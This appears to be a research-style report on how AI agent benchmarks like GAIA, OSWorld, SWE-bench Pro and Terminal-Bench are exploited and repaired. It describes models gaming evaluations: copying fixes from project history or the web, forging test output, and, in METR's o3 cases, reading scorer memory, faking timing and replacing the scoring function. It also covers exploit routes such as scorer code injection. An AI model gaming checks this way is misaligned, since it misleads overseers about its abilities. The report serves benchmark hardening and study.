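Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA to have questions that are easy to understand but take a person many small steps to answer. Each answer is short, and may be a number, a few words or a list. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or an audio recording. The three difficulty levels depend roughly on how many steps and tools the question writers needed to find the answer.

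| Level | All questions | Public questions | Typical work | People's score | People's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 53 | Up to five steps and at most one tool | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 245 | 86 | About five to ten steps with several tools | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | 75 | 26 | Any number of steps and tools | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes |

The counts of public questions, which have published answers, come from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026).

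One Level 3 GAIA question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space. The stored answer is "White; 5876", a surname and a number of minutes. The scorer checks only the name and the number, not whether the agent did the research.

The scorer allows for small differences in form, so "Orange, White" passes if the stored answer is "orange, white". Format can still be a risk for an honest agent, though not for one that copies the stored answer. The astronaut question requires a comma in the thousands, but the stored answer has none, so an agent that follows the instruction passes only if the scorer ignores the comma.

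Mialon and colleagues knew that copying was possible. They wrote that GAIA's tasks "cannot be brute-forced without cheating, for example by memorizing the ground truth". They also listed as a limitation that the scorer doesn't check an agent's reasoning, although people could.

### What 98% on GAIA means

The April GAIA score almost certainly covers only the public questions. Buntz doesn't say which questions the team used, but a count of 165 circulated with the results. *SCOPE* (2025) gives the current split as 165 public and 301 withheld questions, and its experiments use the public ones because answers to the others aren't available. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard also uses the 165 public questions.

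On that set, a score of about 98% means 161 or 162 correct answers. Each question is worth 0.6 percentage points, so we can infer almost nothing about GAIA's security from the gap between 98% and 100%.

The reporting doesn't explain how the exploit agent got its GAIA answers or which questions it missed, and the May paper didn't cover that benchmark. The agent most likely copied the published answers, though this is an inference. Copying would explain the high score but not the misses, because a copied answer should match the one it is graded against. The agent may have had an incomplete or outdated set of answers, or a few questions may have failed for technical reasons, as nine tasks did on SkillsBench.

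If the exploit agent copied answers it found online during the run, a real agent could do the same. Testers can't simply cut off internet access, because many GAIA questions require web research. If the researchers instead gave the exploit agent the answers in advance, its score shows only that the scorer accepts correct answers. The May audit's rules didn't allow supplying answers in advance, but it is unclear whether the April study had the same rules.

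Copying published answers wouldn't work on the 301 withheld questions, but a high score on them doesn't prove that an agent did the work. At the average speed of the people who checked GAIA's questions, one person could answer all 301 in about 53 hours, and checking only the answers wouldn't show that a person had written them.

### OSWorld's tasks and scoring scripts

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a free operating system based on Linux. Xie and colleagues designed 268 of them around a single application, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor, and 101 around several. The median time for a person to complete a task was just under two minutes.

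To score each task, one function collects evidence from the virtual machine and another checks it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies (small records that a website keeps in the browser), an honest agent opens the browser's settings and removes them. The first function then collects the remaining cookies, and the second checks that none belong to Amazon. For a spreadsheet task, the second function might compare the finished file with a reference copy.

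Xie and colleagues wrote 134 functions for checking results and spent about two hours per task developing and testing the scoring. Two team members who hadn't written the task then tried it, partly to find wrong passes and wrong failures. The team left more deliberate attempts to defeat the scoring (red-teaming) to future work.

This variety makes it harder to exploit every task in the same way. One patch was enough for all of SWE-bench Verified, but OSWorld averages fewer than three tasks per checking function. A forged spreadsheet won't satisfy a script that checks cookies, so an exploit agent has to produce different evidence for different tasks.

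The scripts also run outside the virtual machine, which makes them harder to tamper with than the tests in SWE-bench. However, they mostly check files and settings inside the machine, which the agent controls. Wang and colleagues found about 300 tasks in which an agent could produce the few features that the script checked without doing the work.

Such a result can be hard to tell from a legitimate shortcut. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and code. An agent that uses a short program to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, for example, has still done what the user wanted.

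In another task, an agent can pass without giving the user what they wanted. The user has a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that zooms out to an impractical 10% also passes.

### The score for always giving up

Xie and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks in OSWorld, often because the user asks for a feature the application doesn't have. The agent passes these by declaring that it can't do the task. It doesn't have to give a reason, so an agent that immediately gives up on every task in the benchmark passes all 30 and scores 8.1%.

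An agent can score 8.1% by always giving up, so 8.1% is a better baseline than zero for judging an agent's skill. An agent can still score lower, down to zero, if it fails the possible tasks and keeps trying the impossible ones. Of the 26 results that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, 21 were below 8.1%. The best was GPT-4's 12.24%, equivalent to only about 15 more tasks than the baseline.

Wang and colleagues count this credit as a gap in the evaluation logic. But it makes sense to include impossible tasks, because a useful assistant should recognise when it can't do what the user wants. Giving up earns nothing on the other 339 tasks, so it can't produce a high score without another exploit.

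### How OSWorld went from 73% to 100%

The April score of 73% equals about 269 of the 369 tasks, though the number passed may differ because OSWorld sometimes gives partial credit. If the exploit agent got 30 of its passes by giving up, it needed to pass about 239 of the 339 possible tasks, or 71%.

The reporting doesn't cover which tasks the exploit agent failed or how it passed the others. The varied scoring is a likely reason for the misses, but technical problems may also have contributed. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks depend on live internet data, which can change. Another eight need Google Drive, and Xie and colleagues let testers skip these because they may not start properly. Together these are about 45 tasks, so even if the agent missed all of them, they would account for fewer than half of its roughly 100 misses.

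In May, Wang and colleagues reported exploits that covered all 369 OSWorld tasks. An agent could pass about 300 tasks by producing results with only the required features, and the 30 impossible ones by giving up. If the two groups don't overlap, they total about 330 tasks, or 89%.

A more serious flaw exposed the remaining tasks. In one task, the scorer ran text from the virtual machine as part of its own program, so an agent could run code outside the virtual machine and overwrite the scores of other tasks. The variety of the scripts gave no protection against this, because the agent did not have to satisfy them.

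The May audit was also designed so that, after each run, the auditing agent examined the tasks it had failed to exploit, changed its approach and tried again until it ran out of ideas or reached a near-perfect score. The April score was therefore the result of the team's first published attempt, not the highest score an exploit could reach.

### Comparison with people and honest agents

The table compares the exploit agent with people and with the best reported scores of agents that attempted the tasks.

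| | GAIA | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit agent, April 2026 | About 98% | 73% |
| Exploit agent, May 2026 | Not audited | 100% |
| People | 92% | 72.36% |
| Agents attempting the tasks | 92.36%, probably on withheld questions; 76.4% on public questions | 90.2% |

On GAIA's public questions, the exploit agent scored well above recent agents. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), published in October, reports 76.4% for the better of the two agents it tested. The strongest general-purpose agent on Princeton's leaderboard scored 74.6%. Scores from different groups aren't always comparable, because some groups change the scoring. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, for example, adds a check of the answer's meaning to the usual matching.

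The higher figure, 92.36%, belongs to a system called OPS-Agentic-Search and appears in a July 2026 list by Steel.dev, which provides web browsers for AI agents. The system probably answered the withheld questions, because 92.36% matches 278 correct answers out of 301 but no whole number out of 165. If so, it did about as well as people on questions whose answers it couldn't look up.

On OSWorld, the exploit agent beat people by only two or three tasks, and those people were computer science students who hadn't used the software before. An ordinary agent had also reached this level by December 2025, when Simular (2025) announced a score of 72.6% for its Agent S, so no one could have told from the scores alone which of the three was faking results.

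Ordinary agents have since scored higher on OSWorld than the April exploit's 73%. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reported that the Chinese system Shizai Agent led the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%. In September, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gave a score of 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These comparisons are approximate because the tasks have changed since Xie and colleagues tested people in 2024. XLANG, the University of Hong Kong lab behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in a July 2025 update. Epoch AI found that the lab had changed another 10% of the task instructions since then. OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026, and the best agent on Steel.dev's July list scored 62.6% on it.

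An honest agent may never reach 100% on the older version. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks, including some with wrong reference answers. In one, the agent has to fill the gaps in a table and calculate a value. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that answered 25.27 would fail. Such errors don't lower an exploit agent's score, because it only has to produce output that the scorer accepts.

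## Could the scoring be repaired?

The scoring could be repaired on some of the benchmarks, but others needed a different design. For the May paper, Wang and colleagues tried to repair all ten benchmarks they had audited, including five of the April eight. Their first repairs brought the hack rate below 10% on WebArena and OSWorld and down to 23% on SWE-bench Pro, but left it at 80% or more on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. These repairs were experimental, and the paper doesn't say whether the maintainers adopted any of them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro have since made changes of their own.

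### The repair experiment

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent the working exploit for each benchmark, together with the list of flaws behind it, and had it change the benchmark's software to block them. BenchJack then audited the repaired version and tried to build a new exploit. Anthropic's Claude Code did both jobs. The experiment compares three numbers for each benchmark:

- the hack rate of the original exploit before the repair
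- the hack rate of the same exploit after the repair
- the hack rate of a new exploit, written for the repaired version.

The second number fell to almost zero on nearly every benchmark. That is weak evidence of security, because the coding agent had seen the exploit it was supposed to block. The third number is more useful, because a real agent can try another exploit when one is blocked.

| Benchmark | Original exploit | New exploit after the first repair | New hack rate |
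|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 | 23.4% |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 | 7.9% |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 | 6.4% |

The repairs worked poorly on most of the other five benchmarks. The hack rate didn't change on FrontierSWE, MLE-bench or SkillsBench, and it fell only from 99% to 69% on NetArena. On AgentBench it fell by more than half, from 33% to 15%.

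The failed repairs were reasonably careful. On Terminal-Bench, the coding agent corrected the error that let a run with no tests earn full credit and repaired several individual tasks. It also had the harness mark the beginning and end of the real test output with a random code that the tested agent couldn't guess. But the tests still ran in a container where the tested agent had administrator rights, so it could control the programs that wrote the output between the marks.

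On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected any submission containing the kind of file the first exploit used and ignored log lines that didn't look like real test results. But the submitted code still ran alongside the tests and could write to the log. The new exploit failed on 100 tasks, mostly from Django, which has its own format for test results.

SWE-bench Pro got the most thorough repair of the ten. The repair moved the program that interprets test output out of the container and onto the computer running the harness. It also made the scorer's remaining files read-only, cut off the network, and rejected any run that reported a required test as both passed and failed.

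Wang and colleagues credit this design for the difference between 23% on SWE-bench Pro and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison overstates the repair's effect, because SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects. All 171 new passes on SWE-bench Pro came from its 266 Python tasks, a hack rate of 64%. The new exploit passed none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

The WebArena repair moved the reference answers out of the task records and stopped the agent's browser from opening files on the computer it ran on. The 52 remaining passes all came from loose text matching. This result is more reliable than the original 812 out of 812, which depended partly on the auditors' program answering in place of the judge.

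The repaired OSWorld scorer no longer ran text from the virtual machine as part of its own program. All 29 tasks that the new exploit passed were impossible tasks, where the agent gets credit for giving up. The repaired scorer required the agent to do something before giving up, but still didn't require it to give a reason. The true hack rate may have been higher than 7.9%, because the new exploit didn't use another flaw that Wang and colleagues still list as open. The scorer relies on files and settings that the agent controls, which had exposed about 300 tasks in the first audit.

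### Three rounds of repair

The team then repeated the cycle of repair and audit on SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench, the four benchmarks where the first repair had cut the hack rate by more than half. The cycle ended when either the audit could no longer produce a working exploit or the remaining flaws couldn't be fixed without redesigning the benchmark.

The hack rate fell with every round. All four benchmarks ended below 10%, and OSWorld and WebArena reached zero within three rounds.

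A hack rate of zero means only that this auditor found no more exploits, and an auditor can miss a lot, as happened with AgentBench. The original exploit passed only the 300 database tasks. After the first repair, a new exploit passed 135 tasks in which the agent works with an operating system. Together the two exploits passed 435 of the 903 tasks, although two-thirds of the benchmark had seemed safe based on the original hack rate.

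Using Claude Code for both the repairs and the audits is another reason for caution, because it may overlook the same flaw in both. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which stronger agents that took no part in the repairs attack the repaired scorers. That is closer to real use, because people will use a benchmark to test models that didn't exist when its maintainers last checked it.

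The team left SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench out of the repeated rounds, so the paper doesn't show how two more rounds would have affected them. Wang and colleagues expected little improvement, because they regard a shared environment as a design choice that code changes can't undo.

### Isolation as the condition for lasting repair

Across the ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was that the scorer's data came from a different container, process or user account than the agent's. Where the agent and the scorer shared an environment, the agent could change each new safeguard too.

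Smaller measures helped once that separation was in place. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring with fixed rules instead of a language-model judge, and reporting results in a structured format instead of printed text. They also recommend that a scorer fail any run in which something is missing or inconsistent. Lists of forbidden files were much less effective, because they cover only the routes to cheating someone has already thought of.

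The rule can't apply to everything the scorer reads, because the agent has to hand over its work. A scorer can compare a short answer with the reference answer without running anything, but to test a program it has to run the agent's code. The tests in SWE-bench load that code into the same process as the test runner. Moving the tests to a new container doesn't separate the agent's code from the test runner if the code moves with them.

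*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark published in November, shows one way to handle this. Its scorer rebuilds the agent's program from the source code and runs it under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. It stops all the agent's processes before calculating the result. The score is zero if the program fails to build or fewer tests run than should have. The developers also attacked the scorer with submissions that did no work.

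Isolation also doesn't protect answers that are available elsewhere. The repair to MLE-bench removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but the new exploit still passed 74 of 75 competitions because the answers could be rebuilt from public data. Similarly, moving the scorer for GAIA, which wasn't part of the experiment, wouldn't protect answers that are already published, so its withheld questions are the safer test.

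FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench weren't part of the experiment either. FieldWorkArena's simple check should be easy to replace, since the benchmark already has a separate program that compares answers with the reference. The repair to WebArena's judge is the obvious model for CAR-bench. It marked off the agent's text from the instructions, limited its length and required a verdict in a fixed form. It is unclear how well this works, because the new WebArena exploit didn't target the judge.

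### The risk of failing correct work

A scorer that failed every submission would have a hack rate of zero, so a repaired benchmark also has to pass legitimate solutions. Wang and colleagues don't report testing this, and at least two of their OSWorld repairs could reject such solutions. One gives zero on any task whose reference answer comes from the virtual machine, however well the agent does it. Another fails an agent that immediately recognises an impossible task and says so.

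OSWorld and WebArena were already marking some correct work as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every trajectory, and two groups of people separately reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

On WebArena, 5 of the 23 failures were correct work that the scorer had rejected. In one, the agent had correctly identified which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. On OSWorld, the scorer had rejected correct work in 8 of 57 cases, and another 2 failures came from broken tasks. One of those tasks called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

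The samples are small, and Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their results don't show how often the scorers passed bad work. They do show the risk of stricter text matching in WebArena. It might remove the last 52 passes, but it could also reject more correct answers that are worded differently.

### A checklist for benchmark designers

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before they release a benchmark.

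| Group | Questions | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the scorer outside the agent's container, keep reference answers out of it, and copy the agent's work out before checking it |
| Input handling | 4 | Never run the agent's text as code, and check that its output has the expected form |
| Language-model judges | 5 | Separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions, and compare verdicts with fixed rules where possible |
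| Scoring | 5 | Don't accept partial matches for short answers, and don't leave crashed tasks out of the total |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Check the content of answers in every type of task, and test an agent that returns nothing |
| Permissions | 5 | Give the agent only the powers and internet access that the tasks need |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Review the scorer as an attacker would, then attack the whole evaluation |

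Testing with an agent that returns nothing is probably the easiest item to carry out. The designer runs this empty agent on every task, and any task on which it scores above zero has a gap in its evaluation logic. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successful. That paper offered its own checklist nine months before the April study, and applying it to another benchmark, CVE-Bench, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

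The empty agent would probably have exposed the flaw in FieldWorkArena, which checked only who had sent the last message. It wouldn't have exposed the flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where an empty submission fails every task's fail-to-pass tests, or OSWorld's credit for giving up, which an agent earns only by declaring a task impossible. Designers also need to try an agent that attacks the scorer, which is the purpose of the checklist's last group.

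### What maintainers have changed since April

Terminal-Bench has changed the most. Version 2.1, released on 6 May, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The fixes dealt with outside software that had changed since the tasks were written, time or memory limits that were too tight, and instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a database query in one dialect and tested it in another.

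The announcement doesn't mention isolation. Harbor's page for the new version lists 26 changed tasks instead of 28, and says some of the changes made tasks more resistant to reward hacking. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that the new version raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but barely changed their ranking. The repairs therefore mainly helped honest agents that the old tasks had wrongly marked as failing.

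Harbor made the more important security change on 15 May, when it began letting task writers run the scorer in a separate container. The separate container was optional, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 still ran its tests in the agent's container in September.

Terminal-Bench 3.0, which was live by 23 July, made the separation standard. The harness copies the agent's work out of its container, keeps a record of it, and passes it to a second container for scoring. A copy can't include a running server, but Terminal-Bench lists database snapshots and whole virtual machine images among the things agents now submit. Reviewers also run a cheating agent on each new task before accepting it. The new design is close to the structural repair that Wang and colleagues recommended after their own repairs to the older version failed.

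Terminal-Bench 3.0 still gives agents full internet access, with an instruction not to look for solutions to the tasks. The developers call this "surprisingly effective", but it doesn't prevent agents from looking, and separate containers don't reveal whether a solution was copied. Version 4.0 removed two tasks because their solutions had become public. It also adopted a numbering system that shows whether an update requires new runs or only new scoring. If the developers close a loophole in a scorer, they can rescore the saved work without rerunning the agents.

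The leaderboard for version 2.0 instead looks for reward hacking after the run. Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing attempt, has an AI agent review it, and gives zero to any attempt that exploited a loophole. This can catch an agent that copied a solution from the internet, which isolation would miss, but only if the reviewer notices.

SWE-bench Pro also has a new version with 642 tasks, which Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). It scores each submission in a fresh container and blocks the internet while the agent works. Each task passes with the reference solution and fails with an empty submission.

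A fresh container discards anything the agent changed outside its submission. The May exploit for SWE-bench Pro was part of the submission, so it would be carried into the new container and may still work. Dan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and rely on a separate check to find forgeries inside submissions. They also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another group's edition of the benchmark, which blocks a list of websites and revises 102 tasks.

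XLANG released *OSWorld 2.0* in June. Epoch AI describes it as a separate and harder benchmark, so it doesn't repair the original tasks. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the lab checked each task for reward hacking and for correct work being marked as failed. Coding agents wrote tests that tried to get credit without doing the work, two people completed each task independently, and several leading AI agents attempted it.

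These checks address the kind of flaw that let agents pass the original tasks with only the required features in place. For example, if a user asks for the shortest walking route, a scorer that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete a task. An exploit would therefore have to fake far more than a single file or setting. The scorer still checks the final state of an environment that the agent has been changing, so the lab's protection depends more on thorough checks than on isolation.

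OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped using it before the April study. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave contamination as a reason and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The study's exploit agent scored 100% on both benchmarks.

It is unclear whether the maintainers of SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, GAIA, FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench and the original OSWorld have changed their scoring since April. To rely on a new score from any of these six, a reader would need to know which version of the harness produced it and whether the agent could access the scorer.

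## Do real AI models get their scores this way?

On SWE-bench Pro, several recent models earned many of their passes without working out the fix themselves. They mostly looked up the developers' published solution, and did not tamper with the scorer as the Berkeley exploit did. Confirmed cases are much rarer on Terminal-Bench. The main audits of real runs don't cover WebArena, FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench, GAIA or OSWorld.

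### A possible exploit is not an inflated score

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of the exploits hard to devise. BenchJack could read the scorer's code, whereas a model taking the test usually sees only the task and its working environment, and has not been asked to cheat.

Someone could therefore accept every April result and still trust the leaderboards. For example, if no model has taken over the test runner on SWE-bench, that flaw hasn't raised any published score.

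In reply, Wang and colleagues point to earlier incidents. In one, the developers of a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records of past changes. This shows that models can get scores this way, but finding out how often they do requires reading the trajectories, because a score looks the same however the agent earned it. Two companies have read them on a large scale for SWE-bench Pro.

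### Scale AI's audit

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of its five benchmarks are relevant here, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The team works at Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro.

A simple program first searched each trajectory for warning signs, such as use of a project's history or outside websites. A language-model judge then read the trajectory and decided whether the agent had earned the pass. A second judge challenged that verdict, looking for cheating if the first had accepted the pass and testing the evidence if the first had rejected it. Another model settled disagreements, which changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

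The audit separates unearned passes from violations. An unearned pass is any credit given without a real solution to the task. The judges called one a violation only if they had evidence of a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the score. On another of the five benchmarks, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The judges called that pass unearned but not a violation.

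To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories independently. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31. In the other eight cases, the same researcher was always harsher, so the rates depend partly on how strict the standard is.

The table shows how many passed tasks involved a confirmed violation. Each company's models are compared on tasks that all of them passed, except that some of the newest models passed fewer and so have smaller sets.

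| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 3 of 67 (4.5%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (1.9%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 1 of 78 (1.3%) |
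| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 10 of 78 (12.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) | 0 of 68 (0%) |

Most of the violations on SWE-bench Pro involved the project's history. The containers held a record of every change to the project, including the developers' later fix for the bug the agent was supposed to solve. In a task from Ansible, a program for managing computers, the agent searched this record, found the fix and copied it.

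Violations can greatly change how capable a model appears. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks it attempted, but 39 of those passes were violations, which leaves 13. Fable 5.1 passed 36, of which 4 were violations, which leaves 32, so excluding violations reverses the two models' ranking. The count of 13 probably understates Fable 5's ability, because the model might have solved some of the 39 tasks itself if it hadn't found the answers.

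A change in the set-up may explain part of the fall in the latest figures. Luo and colleagues used existing runs, which did not all give agents the same access to the internet or to the project's history, and a model can't copy a fix it can't reach. They don't conclude from the figures that the newest models have stopped cheating.

A model that stops copying may fail the task and drop out of the comparison, but this had only a small effect. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%. The number of attempts can't explain the earlier rise either, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to commit a violation.

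The percentages also can't be applied to the whole benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 tasks in their sample, which suggests that the sample over-represented tasks these models could pass.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, only GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation rate above 5%. In one violation on that benchmark, the task gave the first six characters of the correct answer as a clue, and the agent was supposed to work out the answer from an image. Instead, it made up a value that produced an output starting with those six characters.

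Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks from two benchmarks and had agents attempt them again. In one task, the repair blocked the route an agent had used but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

### How much of the score depends on looking up the fix?

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a separate audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells a coding agent. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the trajectory but not whether the run had passed. It found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

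In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file online and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes closed. It removed the project's history while the agent worked and blocked the internet, except for approved sites for downloading software packages. The table shows the results for the two models whose scores fell sharply.

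| Model | Usual set-up | Restricted set-up | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point.

These figures indicate how much looking up the fix added to the score, which the violation rates don't measure. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs used a retrieved fix, that is about 400 tasks. But with the routes closed, the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks, so it could probably have solved roughly three-quarters of the 400 without help. This is a rough estimate, because results vary from run to run and the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate research.

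*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of inflation as a simple difference:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut available, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the restricted run gives an estimated inflation of 14.1 points. A violation rate of 63% is consistent with that estimate, because the rate measures how often violations occur, not how many points they add.

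Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and Cursor has one. But the score of Cursor's own model fell the most, a result the company would not have wanted to invent. Jain also warns that the figures depend on the instructions. Agents tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Others have seen the same behaviour. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models did not use the history. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so it too has an interest. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that publishes its own scores, found agents using both the history and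 the network. After CAIS blocked access to the history and the main GitHub addresses, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own agent program, compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. That three-point gap could easily have other causes, so there is little sign that GPT-5.4's published score was badly inflated.

Whether a score includes looked-up fixes therefore depends on who ran the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up with no network access and no project history after the date of the original issue, so a model can't look up fixes by either route. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the project history.

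### A different route from Berkeley's

The Berkeley exploit for SWE-bench Pro forged the test results without fixing the bug, whereas the models in these audits mostly submitted a real fix that someone else had written. As with a memorised fix, the scorer correctly passed the patch, but the score was little evidence of the model's own ability.

It is also less obvious that the models did anything wrong. A programmer who finds that the developers have already fixed a bug would normally use their fix, and most employers would be pleased. Jain accepts that some tests should allow such searches, because finding and using existing work is part of the job. But the score is misleading when people read it as a measure of problem-solving.

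Sometimes an agent can tell from the task that an answer already exists. In one run on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a reported bug with the copy of the program on its machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

The two routes need different repairs. Isolating the scorer doesn't stop a model from finding a fix on a public website. Cutting off access to the internet and the project's history reduced Opus 4.8's score, but it wouldn't have stopped the forged test results from passing.

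Another audit supports this. Shao and colleagues, mainly at Tencent and two universities, had a language-model judge look for passes in which an agent used a shortcut and got credit for it. They didn't count cases where an agent read a hidden file but didn't use it. They found such passes in 23 of 106 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, 14 of 130 on SWE-bench Pro and 4 of 52 on Terminal-Bench.

These figures are more useful as evidence of how models cheat than as estimates of how often, because the team had already picked out those trajectories as suspicious. On SWE-bench Verified, every case involved an answer the agent could find, such as a public fix. On SWE-bench Pro, the cases involved findable answers or hidden material the agent could read. No case on either benchmark involved a fault in the scoring process. Terminal-Bench did have such a case, in a task based on the programming game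 Core War, where information left over in the scorer gave the agent a loophole.

### Models that did tamper with the scorer

Models do sometimes attack the scorer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes several cases from its tests of OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The program it wrote searched the scoring software's memory for the correct result and returned that. It also interfered with the timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

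These resemble the Berkeley exploits, and o3 came up with them without being told to cheat. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, at 30.4% according to Luo and colleagues. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

METR suggests the main reason may be that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. That made the function easier to get around and may also have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were harder, and the two sets of tasks used different agent software, so METR couldn't isolate the cause.

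Wang and colleagues overstate this finding in their May paper, writing that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. That figure applies only to o3 on RE-Bench. METR had seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but gave no such rate for it. METR also counted failed attempts, including some in which o3 looked for answers that didn't exist, so the figure doesn't measure how many scores were inflated.

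The model seems to have understood what it was doing, at least some of the time. After one of these attempts, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and the answer was no every time. On the task where METR tried telling it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated in a similar way.

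These results from 2025 weaken the argument that scorer tampering is too difficult for a model to think of during a test, but they don't show that o3's scores elsewhere were inflated. METR checked for tampering and left runs where it succeeded out of its published scores.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Wang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence of unreliable scores. They say over half the tasks in a sample had flawed tests that could pass incorrect solutions. But OpenAI found that the tests rejected correct solutions, which is nearly the opposite problem.

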